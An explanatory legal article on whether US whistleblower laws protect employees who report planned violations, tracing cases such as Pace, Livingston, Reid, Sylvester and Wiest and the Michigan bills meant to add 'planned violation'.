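# Whistleblower protection for reporting violations of law that have not yet occurred

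## What does it mean to report a violation that has not yet occurred?

Whistleblower protection laws prohibit employers from punishing employees who report wrongdoing. The United States has no single whistleblower law. Congress has attached protections to many separate statutes, including those on securities fraud, air safety and false billing of the government, and the states have passed their own laws.

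Many whistleblower laws protect an employee who reports "a violation" of law, which leaves unclear whether they cover a report made before the violation occurs. An employee might learn on Tuesday that a manager intends to break the law on Friday, report the plan, and be fired on Wednesday. American courts disagree about whether that employee has a legal remedy, even where the statutes use similar words.

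### The elements of a retaliation claim

A retaliation claim is a legal claim that an employer punished an employee for conduct the law protects. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that investigates such complaints under 25 statutes, lists four shared elements in OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025):

- Protected activity: the report, refusal or other act for which the statute forbids punishment.
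- Employer knowledge: someone who made or influenced the decision knew of the activity or suspected it.
- Adverse action: a step that would discourage a reasonable employee from such activity, such as dismissal, a pay cut or a reassignment.
- Nexus: a causal link between the activity and the adverse action.

How closely the punishment must be linked to the employee's report depends on the statute. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, lost his job after telling his supervisor that two trading-desk leaders were pressing him to skew his reports. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law against corporate fraud. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an employee must show that the protected activity was a contributing factor in the punishment, but need not prove a retaliatory motive. The employer can then escape liability by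 showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the protected activity. Under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraudulent billing of the federal government, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit sets a stricter standard, requiring the employee to show that the employer would not have retaliated but for the protected conduct.

An employee who reports a future violation may have trouble proving the first element, protected activity, and without it the whole claim fails. Barbara Pace worked at a Michigan shelter for survivors of domestic violence. By her account, a colleague said she was going to use the shelter's grant money to buy her daughter a stove. Pace told her superiors and soon lost her job, which the shelter attributed to her behaviour toward a co-worker. In *Pace v. Edel-Harrelson* (2016), the Michigan Supreme Court held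 that Pace had not engaged in protected activity under the state's Whistleblowers' Protection Act because she had reported only a plan. The court therefore did not decide whether she lost her job because of her report or her behaviour.

### Reasonable belief

Employees rarely know all the facts, and most whistleblower laws require only a reasonable belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. The belief must be subjectively reasonable, meaning that the employee actually holds it, and objectively reasonable, meaning that a reasonable person with the same knowledge and training could hold it too.

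The Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board, which decides whistleblower appeals, gave a standard statement of the test in *Sylvester v. Parexel International LLC* (2011). Kathy Sylvester and Theresa Neuschafer worked for Parexel, a company that tests drugs for manufacturers, and they complained that colleagues were entering false times in clinical records. Parexel fired both. An administrative law judge dismissed their Sarbanes-Oxley claims, partly because they had not described an actual violation of the securities and fraud laws that the act covers. The Board reversed. It held that the judge should have considered what the two women believed and whether people with their training and experience could reasonably have believed it. Under this test, a lawyer may have to meet a higher standard than a nurse on a point of law.

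Federal civil servants have their own test for the objective half. A belief qualifies if a disinterested observer, knowing the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily learn, could reasonably conclude that those facts show wrongdoing, according to *Prohibited Personnel Practice 8*, an explainer from the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears these employees' appeals.

A claim can fail because the employee's belief was objectively unreasonable or because the employee did not actually hold it. An employee named Carlson accused the military contractor DynCorp of false claims, but he described conduct that amounted to charging the government too little. The appeals court found his belief objectively unreasonable because he could point to no provision or case that made under-billing a violation, the National Law Review reported. Paul Lisenby, a head of product development at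 the medical device maker Olympus, failed on the second ground. He had told colleagues that the company was breaking Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules on design and testing. Chief Judge Chagares wrote for the Third Circuit in *Lisenby v. Olympus Corp. of the Americas* (2026) that nothing in the complaint suggested Lisenby believed Olympus was submitting false claims for payment, or would do so.

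The test is meant to protect employees who make honest mistakes. Suppose an employee sees an invoice for 200 hours of work at a site she knows was closed, and reports it as false. In fact, the crew worked those hours at another site. No violation occurred, but her report is still protected because her mistake was reasonable.

This reasoning protects an employee who reports a violation that never existed, but it does not by itself protect one who reports a violation that has not happened yet. The employee who misread the invoice believed that a violation had occurred, while the employee who warns on Tuesday about a violation expected on Friday knows that nothing unlawful has happened so far. She has made no mistake to excuse, so to protect her, a court must also hold that the statute covers a belief about a future violation.

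In *Sylvester*, the Administrative Review Board held that an employee may report a violation "about to be committed" if she reasonably believes it is likely to happen. But only one of the earlier decisions it described in support referred to an employer about to break the law. The rest concerned employees who could not prove a violation, which is the separate problem of mistake. A federal court in Puerto Rico later applied the Board's test to an accounting officer who feared that his company would misreport its finances in coming quarters. According to the Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest*, the court let his case go forward because a reasonable person in his post could have believed that a violation was likely to occur.

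### Six stages of a false invoice

A violation that has not yet occurred may range from a passing remark about breaking the law to an act that someone is about to complete. Suppose a manager at a federal contractor plans to submit a false invoice to the government on Friday. The False Claims Act prohibits knowingly presenting a false claim for payment or approval, which the manager has not yet done.

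| Stage | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Monday | The manager wonders aloud about billing for 200 hours that nobody worked. |
| Decision | Tuesday | The manager resolves to do it and tells a colleague. |
| Instruction | Wednesday | The manager orders the bookkeeper to draw up the invoice. |
| Preparation | Thursday | The bookkeeper enters the false hours and saves a draft. |
| Start | Friday, 9 a.m. | The manager logs in to the government's payment system and begins to file. |
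| Completion | Friday, 9.10 a.m. | The government receives the claim. |

If the violation is the act of presenting the claim, it is a future violation through Thursday night, meaning conduct that would break the law if carried out but has not begun. From Tuesday it is also a planned violation, because someone has decided to commit it. At nine on Friday it becomes an ongoing violation, which has begun but not finished. Ten minutes later it is complete, whether or not the government ever pays.

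Few courts would protect a report of Monday's remark alone. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the Merit Systems Protection Board, has accepted some warnings of future violations, but it cautioned that it did not mean to include any "mere thought, suggestion, or discussion" (quoted by the federal employee news site FedSmith, 2007). In a later case, it found that the issue raised in an email about the rumoured closure of a government centre was "certainly not" an imminent violation.

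The plan to buy a stove in the Michigan case had got further. Pace's colleague had reached the decision stage by announcing what she was going to do. By Pace's account, she had also hinted that Pace should record the purchase under a client's name, which comes close to an instruction. The Michigan court still considered this too early. The shelter did not dispute that buying the stove with grant money would have been embezzlement, or that sufficient steps toward buying it would have been an attempt, which is a crime in its own right. A plan can therefore become a present offence before anyone completes it, and when it does so depends on how the law defines that offence.

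On Wednesday, the bookkeeper also has to obey or refuse. Some statutes contain a refusal clause, which protects an employee who declines to take part in conduct that would break the law.

The stages describe how far a scheme has advanced, which is only loosely related to how soon the violation will happen or how likely it is. If the manager's Tuesday decision concerned an invoice due in December, the violation might be nearly certain but still months away. Courts use "imminent" to mean close in time and "likely" to mean probable, and a warning can meet one test but not the other.

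### Questions that look alike

When a statute contains the words "about to", they usually refer to the employee's report rather than to a future violation. Michigan's act protects an employee who "reports or is about to report" a violation or a suspected violation. The phrase covers someone whose employer retaliates before the report is made. It did not help Pace because she had already made her report.

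An airline first officer named Occhione, who wanted promotion to captain, failed a simulator test and told his employer, PSA Airlines, that he was going to the Federal Aviation Administration over how the examiner had run it. An administrative law judge thought his statements were too vague to be protected. The Administrative Review Board disagreed, according to the Department of Labor's *Decisions of the Administrative Review Board* (2014), because the aviation statute covers employees "about to provide" information and so protects those who threaten to complain. The test he objected to had already taken place, and only his report was still to come. With Friday's invoice, by contrast, the employee has already spoken but the manager has not yet acted.

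Employees who claim they were "about to report" a violation still have to prove it. A Michigan worker told her supervisors about a co-worker's conduct and indicated that she might go to the police. Her employer then laid her off. Speaker Law Firm's *Appeals Court* records that the Michigan Court of Appeals found her evidence insufficient, and the State Bar of Michigan's *Rivera v. SVRC Indus., Inc* (2021) records that the state Supreme Court affirmed.

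A future harm is also different from a future violation. A product that injures people may be legal, while a false invoice is illegal even if it endangers no one. The statute for federal civil servants lists the two separately, so employees may disclose either a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The second ground may be called a danger clause, and an employee who relies on it need not identify any breach of law. Lisenby had no such clause to rely on in the False Claims Act. He had warned of harm to patients and had even predicted a violation, since he believed that selling one device in its existing state would mean misrepresenting data to the FDA. But Chagares required a connection to false claims for payment, and neither warning had one.

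Finally, a future violation can be confused with a suspected past one. An employee who suspects a past violation is unsure what has already happened, not what will happen. Michigan broadly protects reports of suspected violations. In a case about an employee who took her concerns over a plea deal to the county's prosecuting attorney, the law firm Plunkett Cooney quoted the state Supreme Court as holding that the existence of actual violations was "not dispositive", because the act also covers suspected ones.

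Pace tried to bring her case into that category by testifying that, when she spoke to the shelter's director, she believed her colleague had already bought the stove. The Michigan Supreme Court said this belief was irrelevant because she had not expressed it, and the record showed that she had reported only the conversation about the plan. The statute might have protected her if she had told the director what she believed. The federal cases are more lenient on this point. According to the Department of Labor summary of Occhione's case, the Board held that an employee's reasonable belief counts whether or not he conveyed it to his employer.

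### The statute's words and the court's reading

Michigan's act protects reports of "a violation or a suspected violation", and the federal civil service statute covers information that an employee reasonably believes "evidences" a violation. Neither phrase mentions the future, but courts have read them in opposite ways. The Michigan justices consulted a dictionary, took "violation" to mean an act that has occurred or is occurring, and declined to add anything the legislature had left out. The Federal Circuit gave more weight to Congress's purpose. In its case, Reid, a financial economist at the Federal Transit Administration, had objected to a proposal to award a contract without competition, which never went through. The court held that a reasonable belief that a violation is imminent is enough (FindLaw, *Reid v. Merit Sys. Protection Bd*, 2007).

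The text of the False Claims Act more directly supports protecting reports of future violations. It protects "efforts to stop 1 or more violations", and a person can stop something before it starts. The Third Circuit therefore protects an employee who reasonably believes that the employer is violating the act or will violate it. An employee within that court's territory who objects on Wednesday to an invoice planned for Friday can be engaging in protected activity. Michigan's act would not protect an employee who took the same warning to a public body there that Wednesday, even though it also covers violations of federal law.

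A legislature can close the gap by adding one phrase to the statute. After a Minnesota court read a statute much like Michigan's to cover only conduct that had already taken place, the state's lawmakers added "planned violation" to it. Nine months after *Pace*, a Michigan representative introduced the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 6021* (2016) to make a similar change. The State Bar of Michigan's *Stefanski v. Saginaw Cnty. 911 Commc'ns Ctr. Auth* (2025) shows that the Michigan Supreme Court was still interpreting the old wording in April 2025.

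## Why do some courts deny protection until a violation exists?

Courts that deny protection mostly rely on the statute's wording. They read "a violation" as one that already exists, so the statute doesn't cover an employee who reports a plan. The fullest statement of this view is the Michigan Supreme Court's *Barbara Pace v Jessica Edel-Harrelson* (2016), the case about the shelter and the stove, which drew on an earlier Minnesota decision. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, the Virginias and the Carolinas, had already adopted a similar rule under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, based on the tense of a verb.

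### The stove and the dictionary

Pace first told two supervisors what her colleague Christy Long, the shelter's operations manager, had said about the grant money. When they did nothing, she went to the executive director, Jessica Edel-Harrelson, in December 2011 or early January 2012. The shelter dismissed Pace on January 18. Long denied discussing a stove, and Edel-Harrelson said she could not recall the conversation with Pace. After Pace sued, Edel-Harrelson looked into the allegation and found no wrongdoing by Long. Michigan's act protects only reports to a "public body", but the shelter conceded that it was one, so a report to its director could count.

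The trial judge dismissed the case because no violation or suspected violation had occurred. The Michigan Court of Appeals revived it in 2015, holding that the act covers an employee who reasonably and in good faith believes that a violation "is being actively planned". The court also accepted Pace's argument that she had reported a suspected past violation, because she believed Long had already bought the stove.

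The Supreme Court reversed in an unsigned opinion that six justices joined and none opposed. It relied on a dictionary that defined "violation" partly as "the act of violating". The justices accepted that a suspicion can be enough, but held that the suspicion must concern something that already exists. Pace had agreed in her deposition that Long was simply telling her "what her intention was", and a stated intention was not enough.

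The justices disregarded Pace's belief about the purchase because she had not shared it with the director. Oddly, she lost protection by passing on only what she had heard. The act excludes reports that an employee knows to be false, but it gives an honest employee a reason to state her suspicions as strongly as she can.

Pace had one claim left, that the shelter had dismissed her in violation of public policy. Michigan employers can generally dismiss employees at will, but courts make exceptions when the employer's reason is one of a few that state law condemns. The Michigan Court of Appeals rejected her claim in *Barbara Pace v Jessica Edel-Harrelson* (April 2016), two months after the Supreme Court's ruling. Judges must find public policy in constitutions, statutes or the common law, and Pace had cited only the whistleblower act. Since the Supreme Court had held that the act does not cover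 reports of planned violations, it could not support a policy of protecting people who make such reports. The court did not consider whether the embezzlement statute would have helped her, because she had not cited it as a separate source.

An employee in her position would have a better argument today. In July 2024, Justice Bolden wrote for the Michigan Supreme Court that a public-policy claim can go forward even where the whistleblower act has its own remedy. A year later, Justice Thomas (2025), in *Jennifer Janetsky v County of Saginaw*, extended such claims to employees punished for trying to "prevent or remedy" a violation. Janetsky, an assistant prosecutor, had pressed her office to withdraw a sentencing recommendation she considered unlawful. Five justices were in the majority and one dissented, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2025).

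The new test covers future violations, but the employee must show that the law "was or would have been violated" in addition to having a reasonable belief. Thomas declined to adopt the more lenient rule of several other states, under which a reasonable belief is enough. Under the new test, Pace would have had to prove that Long would have bought the stove. Janetsky also did more than give a warning, because she drafted the motion to withdraw the recommendation herself. Later courts may have to decide whether a warning alone counts as an attempt to prevent a violation.

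### The plan the university dropped

The Minnesota decision that persuaded the Michigan justices involved John Grundtner, the University of Minnesota's architect. In 2003 the university rejected the only bid for a student centre because it was far over budget. An associate vice president, Michael Perkins, then proposed to invite new bids and negotiate with the lowest bidder. Grundtner objected that this was illegal, and repeated the objection at a meeting on November 5. The next day Perkins took project management away from him, and the following March told him that a reorganisation would eliminate his job. The university never negotiated with a low bidder. For the purposes of its motion to dismiss the case without a trial, it did not dispute that such negotiations would have been illegal.

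At the time, Minnesota's statute protected an employee who in good faith reported "a violation or suspected violation". In *John Grundtner vs. University of Minnesota*, Judge Randall (2007) held for the state's Court of Appeals that reporting the "mere suggestion of improper conduct", which the university did not follow, was not enough to qualify for protection. Grundtner also lost under the statute's refusal clause because nobody had ordered him to approve the method, although the judge accepted that an implied order could count. The court added that Grundtner would have lost his job in the reorganisation anyway.

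The precedents behind this rule were only partly about timing. Randall relied on a 1994 federal decision, which relied on a 1991 Minnesota case. The employee in the 1991 case lost partly because he had given his supervisor legal analysis of proposed business decisions rather than reporting anyone's conduct. Grundtner's role as an adviser also counted against him, since keeping procurement lawful was part of his job. A separate opinion in the Minnesota Court of Appeals' *Kidwell v Sybaritic Inc* put less weight on job duties and concluded that both employees lost because they had not reported illegal conduct.

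Grundtner's warning may also have prevented a violation. Randall wrote that the university eventually accepted Grundtner's advice and that no illegal activity ever started. On this reasoning, an employee who talks the employer out of breaking the law has no protection, because no violation follows. The Michigan court went further than the Minnesota facts required, holding that a stated intention is never a violation, whether or not the person later gives up the plan.

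### What the Minnesota amendment shows

In May 2013 Minnesota changed the statute to protect reports of "a violation, suspected violation, or planned violation". The Michigan justices noted the amendment in a footnote without explaining its significance. They appear to have inferred that Minnesota's lawmakers would not have needed to add "planned violation" if the old wording already covered plans.

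The amendment's text gives this some support. It defines a report as a communication about an "actual, suspected, or planned" violation, which treats a plan as different from a suspicion. The act's title also refers to "additional" protection, but that protection is for state employees, who gained a new right to give information to legislators.

Other parts of the same act look more like a response to the courts. Before 2013 the statute did not define "good faith", and judges developed their own requirements for it, including that the employee must be trying to expose an illegality (Kokoszka, 2020, *Are Minnesota's whistleblower protections effectively exposing illegality or simply blowing hot air?*). The 2013 amendment defined the term without that requirement. In 2017 the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the new definition had replaced its earlier reading of the term (Bremer and Smith,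 2018, *Friedlander and Minnesota Whistleblower Claims*). The paper adds that lawyers for both employers and employees had recognised in 2013 that the changes probably overrode important precedents.

In 2009, before the legislature acted, two Minnesota Supreme Court justices dissented from a ruling against a real estate employee named Kratzer. One of them, Justice Helen Meyer, called the majority's interpretation too narrow and saw a trend toward narrow readings, according to the law firm Gray Plant Mooty. It is therefore plausible that lawmakers added "planned violation" to undo *Grundtner*, just as they replaced the judges' version of good faith. But overriding a court's rule does not prove that the court misread the old statute, because lawmakers may dislike a result even if they think the court read the words correctly.

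The amendment is consistent with either account, so it gives *Pace* little support. The Michigan court had to decide what Michigan lawmakers meant in 1980, and a 2013 amendment by Minnesota lawmakers has little bearing on that. In 2016 the Michigan justices followed an interpretation whose result Minnesota had abandoned three years earlier.

### The training deadline at Wyeth

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects an employee who reports conduct that he "reasonably believes constitutes a violation" of certain fraud and securities laws. Mark Livingston sued under it after losing his job at the drug company Wyeth, where he was responsible for training at a plant in Sanford, North Carolina. The FDA had seized products from two other Wyeth plants, and in October 2000 the company accepted a consent decree, a settlement enforceable by a court. Wyeth later told the FDA that it would complete a new training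 programme by September 30, 2002. It scheduled an internal audit for July 29.

On July 10 Livingston sent managers a memorandum saying that several departments needed more time and that indicating otherwise would mislead auditors, including the FDA. Two weeks later he met the plant's director, Bruce Kaylos. Livingston said Kaylos threatened to fire him and implied that he should hide the problems. Around July 29 Livingston sent a second memorandum, a formal complaint to the company's compliance office. He repeated his warning about what would happen if Wyeth held the audit without full disclosure, and wrote that Kaylos's underlying message was that "we are going to conceal facts".

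Wyeth dismissed Livingston in December, after he threatened to have the police remove the human resources director from a staff party. According to Judge Niemeyer (2008), in *Livingston v. Wyeth Inc*, the plant had already met its September deadline with the help of a "legacy plan", a schedule for closing gaps that remained after a target date. Livingston himself had signed a checklist certifying compliance.

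Niemeyer, writing for two of the three judges, held that an employee must reasonably believe in "an existing violation" because "constitutes" is in the present tense. He took the details of this test from *Jordan v. Alternative Resources Corp.*, the same court's 2006 decision under Title VII, the federal law against workplace discrimination. Under that approach, the employee must reasonably believe that a violation has already happened or is in progress. A belief that one is about to happen "upon some future contingency" is not enough.

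Livingston lost partly because of the tense of the verb, but also because the majority thought his prediction depended on too many assumptions. To expect a false statement to the FDA, he had to assume that the programme would be late, that Wyeth would have no acceptable legacy plan, and that it would then lie about its progress. Securities fraud would also require deceiving shareholders about something that mattered to them, in a company with revenue of about $14 billion. A court that protected warnings of probable violations could have rejected his claim on these grounds too. The trial judge had asked whether Wyeth "appeared to be ready to commit wrongdoing", and also ruled against Livingston.

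Judge Michael dissented. He agreed that an employee cannot rely on conjecture about hypothetical events but, citing *Jordan* itself, would have protected a reasonable belief that a violation "was taking shape", that "a plan was in motion" or that a violation was likely.

The dissenting judge also disputed the majority's facts. He argued that the plant had missed its deadline, because the consent decree did not allow Wyeth to change the schedule without the FDA's written approval, and a legacy plan was only an internal document. A company investigator had also found supervisors recording untrained workers as trained. If so, Livingston was reporting concealment that had already begun. This part of the dissent is persuasive, because a court deciding whether to hold a trial must read disputed evidence in the employee's favour. According to Kaylos's own notes of the July meeting, Livingston accused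 him of trying to mislead the FDA, but the majority relied on Livingston's statement that he had made no such accusation.

The full Fourth Circuit overruled *Jordan* in 2015 in *Boyer-Liberto v. Fontainebleau Corp.*, a workplace harassment case. That case did not concern Sarbanes-Oxley, but it removed the main precedent the *Livingston* majority had relied on for its timing rule.

### How strong is the textual argument?

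Courts that deny protection start from the principle that judges should apply a statute's plain words without adding to them. The Michigan justices accused the Court of Appeals of expanding the act "without legislative approval". But the act refers to "a violation" without saying whether the violation must already exist or may only be planned, so both courts had to add to its words.

The courts then reason that "violation" ordinarily means something that has happened or is happening. The dictionary definition, "the act of violating," does not settle this because it does not specify when the act occurs. Words for events can also refer to the future, as when people announce a wedding or report a strike that will take place next week. Still, someone who hears that an employee "reported a theft" will usually assume that the theft has already happened. The Michigan court's reading of ordinary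 usage was therefore reasonable, but the meaning was not as plain as the court claimed.

The argument based on the verb "constitutes" is weaker. Niemeyer allowed protection for reports of violations that had already ended, which a strict present-tense reading would also exclude. The word can also describe how the law classifies conduct, regardless of when it occurs. For example, "billing for hours that nobody worked constitutes fraud" applies to future invoices as well as past ones.

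A "suspected violation", like a suspected theft, is most naturally one that may already have happened. Employees may reply that the phrase also covers future violations, since people often suspect what others are going to do, but this is probably their weakest reply.

Supporters of *Pace* can also argue that legislatures refer to future events explicitly when they want to cover them. Michigan's act protects an employee who "reports or is about to report" a violation, wording that covers a future report but does not mention a future violation. The justices did not make this argument, although it may be better evidence than another state's amendment. The best reply is that legislators who thought about retaliation before a report may never have considered whether a plan counts as a violation.

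Finally, employees can appeal to the act's purpose. The Michigan Court of Appeals (2022) described the act's goal as removing barriers to reporting when it allowed a banker's claim in *Wilk v. State Bank*. Judge Markey (2022), dissenting in *Matthew Wilk v The State Bank and Ronald Justice*, thought the result contrary to *Pace*. The state Supreme Court has also read another word in the same sentence of the act broadly, holding in April 2025 that a violation of "a law" can include a violation of the common law, according to Speaker Law's *Michigan Supreme Court Expands Scope of Protection Under Whistleblower Protection Act*. But common law is law in the ordinary sense, while it remains disputed whether a plan to violate the law is a violation.

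Employers could make the same argument in Texas, where the statute protects a public employee who "reports a violation of law". A separate opinion in a Texas Supreme Court case cites a 1996 ruling that the employee must reasonably believe the conduct "constitutes" a violation, the same verb that mattered in *Livingston*. In *Texas Health and Human Services Commission v. Dimitria Pope and Shannon Pickett*, Justice Busby applied the statute strictly to two employees who had at most disagreed with enforcement policies that managers were free to choose. He decided that case on whether they had reported a violation at all, so it does not settle whether Texas protects an employee who reports a definite plan to break the law.

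### Bills to add "planned violation" in Michigan

Michigan legislators have introduced at least four bills that would reverse the result in *Pace*. The 2016 bill was the narrowest. It covered planned violations and "a direction to participate in or cover up" an actual or planned violation. The language about directions would have helped Pace, because she said Long had hinted about the paperwork. The bill went to the House Committee on Government Operations in November 2016 and did not become law.

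The later bills went further. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 6033* (2022) would have covered planned violations, protected reports to a supervisor as well as to a public body, and extended the time limit for suing from 90 days to two years. It would also have given the first employee to report a violation 30 per cent of any money the state recovered through the report. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4396* (2023) repeated most of this and expressly protected employees who refuse to take part in a planned violation. Both bills were referred to committees, but neither became law. When Thomas quoted the act in July 2025, it still covered only "a violation or a suspected violation".

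Representative Kimberly Edwards, the first sponsor listed on the 2023 bill, tried again with a nearly identical bill, the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4323* (2025). It went to the Committee on Economic Competitiveness on April 16, 2025. Open States' *HB 4323* (2025) lists no votes on it, and BillTrack50's *MI HB4323* (2025) still showed it in committee in June 2026. If it does not pass by the end of the 2025–2026 session, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

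## Why do other courts protect a warning under similar words?

Other courts have protected employees who warned of coming violations, under statutes that refer to the future no more clearly than Michigan's does. They start from the legislature's purpose and see no reason to exclude a warning just because the statute is silent about timing. Most of these decisions concern federal civil servants or employees of public companies.

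### The contract the agency never awarded

In *Ward v. Department of the Army* (1995), the Merit Systems Protection Board held that the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal civil servants, protects disclosures of a potential violation if the potential wrongdoing is "real and immediate". The board reasoned that if the Act protected only reports of violations that had already occurred, employees who saw one coming would have to report it without protection or stay silent and risk sharing the blame. It also thought Congress wanted to encourage disclosures that would protect taxpayers from illegality and waste.

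Eleven years later the same board ruled against Robena Reid, the economist at the Federal Transit Administration. The agency had temporarily assigned her to its budget office in April 2004, and the budget director, Kristin Clarke, asked her to prepare the documents for a cost accounting project. Reid said Clarke told her to write them to justify giving the contract to a large business without competition. That September Reid told Clarke and two other officials that this would break federal rules on open competition and on awards to small, disadvantaged businesses. The agency never went ahead with the plan. Reid said that one of the officials later punished her and that she lost her permission to work from home.

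An administrative judge dismissed her appeal without a hearing, partly because the agency never did what she had objected to. He reasoned that she therefore could not reasonably have believed her information showed a violation. He was judging what she believed in September by what the agency did afterwards. The full board let the decision stand.

The Federal Circuit reversed in *Reid v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2007). Judge Lourie wrote that Congress had legislated "in broad terms", and that leaving out violations that were never carried out would be a "cramped reading" unless the statute's language excluded them. A reasonable belief that a violation was imminent was therefore enough. He adopted the reasoning in *Ward*, adding that the government gains more from a chance to prevent wrongdoing than to clean up after it.

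Lourie excluded any "mere thought, suggestion, or discussion" because employees and supervisors should be free to talk over possible courses of action, and such talk may prevent a violation. But he refused to exclude instructions to break the law just because nobody carried them out. He wrote that the point at which discussion becomes instruction depends on the facts.

Reid's case closely resembles that of John Grundtner, the University of Minnesota architect. Each objected to a plan to get around procurement rules, which the employer then dropped. The main factual difference is that Clarke had allegedly told Reid to prepare the paperwork, while nobody had ordered Grundtner to approve the negotiations. Lourie might have treated Grundtner's objection as part of a healthy discussion. But the Minnesota court ruled as it did because the university never broke the law, and Lourie rejected that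 reasoning.

*Reid* is a less certain guide to how close a violation must be. At that stage Reid only had to make non-frivolous allegations, and the court left the board to decide whether she could prove them. Lourie did not say how soon the agency might have awarded the contract, and he called the violation "imminent", "impending" and "potential" without distinguishing among the terms.

### Did *Sylvester* need to address future violations?

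*Livingston* required an existing violation under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Three years later, in *Sylvester* (2011), the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board read the same words to protect employees who reasonably believe that a violation is likely.

Lawyers give less weight to dicta, a court's remarks on a point it did not need to decide. The board's statement looks like dicta because Kathy Sylvester and Theresa Neuschafer had reported things that had already happened at Parexel. A colleague had filled gaps in patients' charts with the current time instead of the time of the test, and Neuschafer alleged that Parexel had passed the false data on as accurate, by mail and over the internet.

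The board had a simpler ground for reversing the administrative law judge. He had called the women's fraud allegations speculative "until enforcement action is taken", which amounted to demanding proof of a violation. The board only had to say that a reasonable belief is enough, even if it turns out to be mistaken.

The opposing argument is that entering a false time on a patient's chart is not itself one of the violations listed in the act, which covers mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, and fraud against shareholders. The women alleged "actual or potential" fraud, and part of it had not happened yet, since Sylvester expected Parexel's clients to submit the studies to the government later. The board noted that a violation may be only one step in a process that leads to shareholder fraud. It reversed the judge partly because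 he insisted on "an illegal act that had already taken place."

The statement was therefore more than an aside. But the board did not have to consider an employee who knew that nothing unlawful had happened yet, so *Sylvester* supports such an employee less strongly than its wording suggests.

The board also largely failed to address *Livingston*. Parexel's clinic was in Baltimore, which is in the Fourth Circuit, but the majority's discussion of future violations did not mention that court's rule. The majority cited a different Fourth Circuit decision, *Welch v. Chao* (2008), which held that an employee need not complain of an actual violation. But the passage it relied on concerned employees who are mistaken about whether a violation exists.

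Judge Brown, who wrote separately, did address *Livingston*. He accepted that its "existing violation" formula might be literally correct, but agreed with the *Livingston* dissent that the discrimination cases underlying the formula supported a broader reading. Brown also quoted a 2009 decision in which the First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, described the act as covering complaints about "specified potential unlawful conduct".

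### The party at the Atlantis resort

Jeffrey Wiest's case raised the timing question more directly. He had worked for about 31 years in the accounting department of Tyco Electronics, whose former parent company had been through a scandal over its chief executive's spending. In mid-2008 he received a request to pay for a $350,000 company event at the Atlantis resort in the Bahamas. The costs included $3,000 for mermaid greeters and costumed pirates, and $2,350 for a tattoo artist, limbo and other items.

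Wiest refused to process the payment. He emailed his supervisor that the request wrongly charged the whole cost to advertising, and that the company should treat some of it as income for the employees who attended because they were bringing guests. Managers looked into it and found that the five-day event included one 90-minute business meeting. According to Wiest's complaint, they concluded that paying the bill as submitted would have misstated the company's accounts and produced a fraudulent tax deduction. Tyco still held the event, but treated it as income for the employees and raised their bonuses to cover the extra tax.

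In September 2009 Tyco told Wiest that it was investigating him over two basketball tickets, a relationship with a co-worker ten years earlier and alleged sexual comments. He went on medical leave, and Tyco fired him seven months later. When he sued, the trial judge dismissed his Sarbanes-Oxley claim, partly because she followed *Livingston* and required a reasonable belief in an existing violation.

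The Third Circuit reversed by two votes to one in *Wiest v. Lynch* (2013). Judge Vanaskie wrote that *Sylvester* had interpreted the statute reasonably, given its purpose of combating corporate wrongdoing. He wrote that it would frustrate that purpose to make an employee who knows a violation is imminent wait for it to occur, when an earlier report might have prevented it. He held that Wiest's email about the Atlantis event could be protected activity because Wiest "foresaw" a fraudulent deduction and a misstatement of the accounts.

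Wiest had also objected to a $335,000 conference at the Wintergreen resort in Virginia. The chief financial officer had approved it, but according to Wiest, that officer could approve only up to $100,000 and the chief executive had to authorise anything more. As far as Wiest knew, Tyco paid without the chief executive's approval. The court held that this objection could be protected too.

Under *Livingston*, which requires an existing violation, Wiest would oddly have had more trouble getting protection for the objection that succeeded than for the one that failed. His Wintergreen objection failed, and he could point to an approval that had already broken company rules. His Atlantis objection worked, so the company never made the false entry. Tyco could reply that someone had already begun the Atlantis misstatement by submitting the costs as advertising, but Vanaskie did not rely on that.

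The majority accepted warnings of future violations but still rejected Wiest's weaker claims. He had held up a $218,000 payment for a conference at the Venetian resort in Las Vegas because the request lacked an agenda and proper accounting details. The court held that no reasonable person would have seen missing paperwork as a violation of the listed laws. It also rejected his claims about a lavish holiday party and a baby shower because he alleged only that he had "raised questions" about them.

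Judge Jordan dissented. He saw the emails as "a bookkeeper's sensible inquiries" about how to record expenses, and found no hint in them that anything was false. The majority had said that Wiest could reasonably have believed the Atlantis plan violated one of the listed laws, and Jordan asked which one. He thought a trained accountant with more than thirty years' experience should know the difference between an accounting mistake and securities fraud. He also argued that an employer has to be able to tell that someone is blowing the whistle, and that under the majority's approach almost any question about an accounting error would count as whistleblowing.

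These objections are serious but have little to do with timing. Jordan described the test as a reasonable belief that unlawful behaviour of the listed kinds has "occurred or [is] threatened". He would have dismissed Wiest's claim because Wiest had not pointed to fraud, past or future. None of the three judges defended *Livingston*'s rule that a violation must already exist.

### What is left of *Wiest* after *Loper Bright*?

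Vanaskie applied *Chevron* deference, a doctrine named after a 1984 Supreme Court decision. It generally required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute that the agency administers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Court Watcher* (2024). He therefore asked whether the review board's interpretation was reasonable, and did not hold that it was the best one.

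The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now interpret ambiguous statutes independently, so a court that relied on *Wiest*'s method today would make a legal error. It might still be able to rely on *Wiest*'s result, because the Supreme Court said it was not calling earlier decisions into question merely for having relied on *Chevron*. How far this protects appeals court decisions is less clear, and *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (2026), an article on the ruling's effects, lists respect for earlier interpretations of statutes among the unresolved issues.

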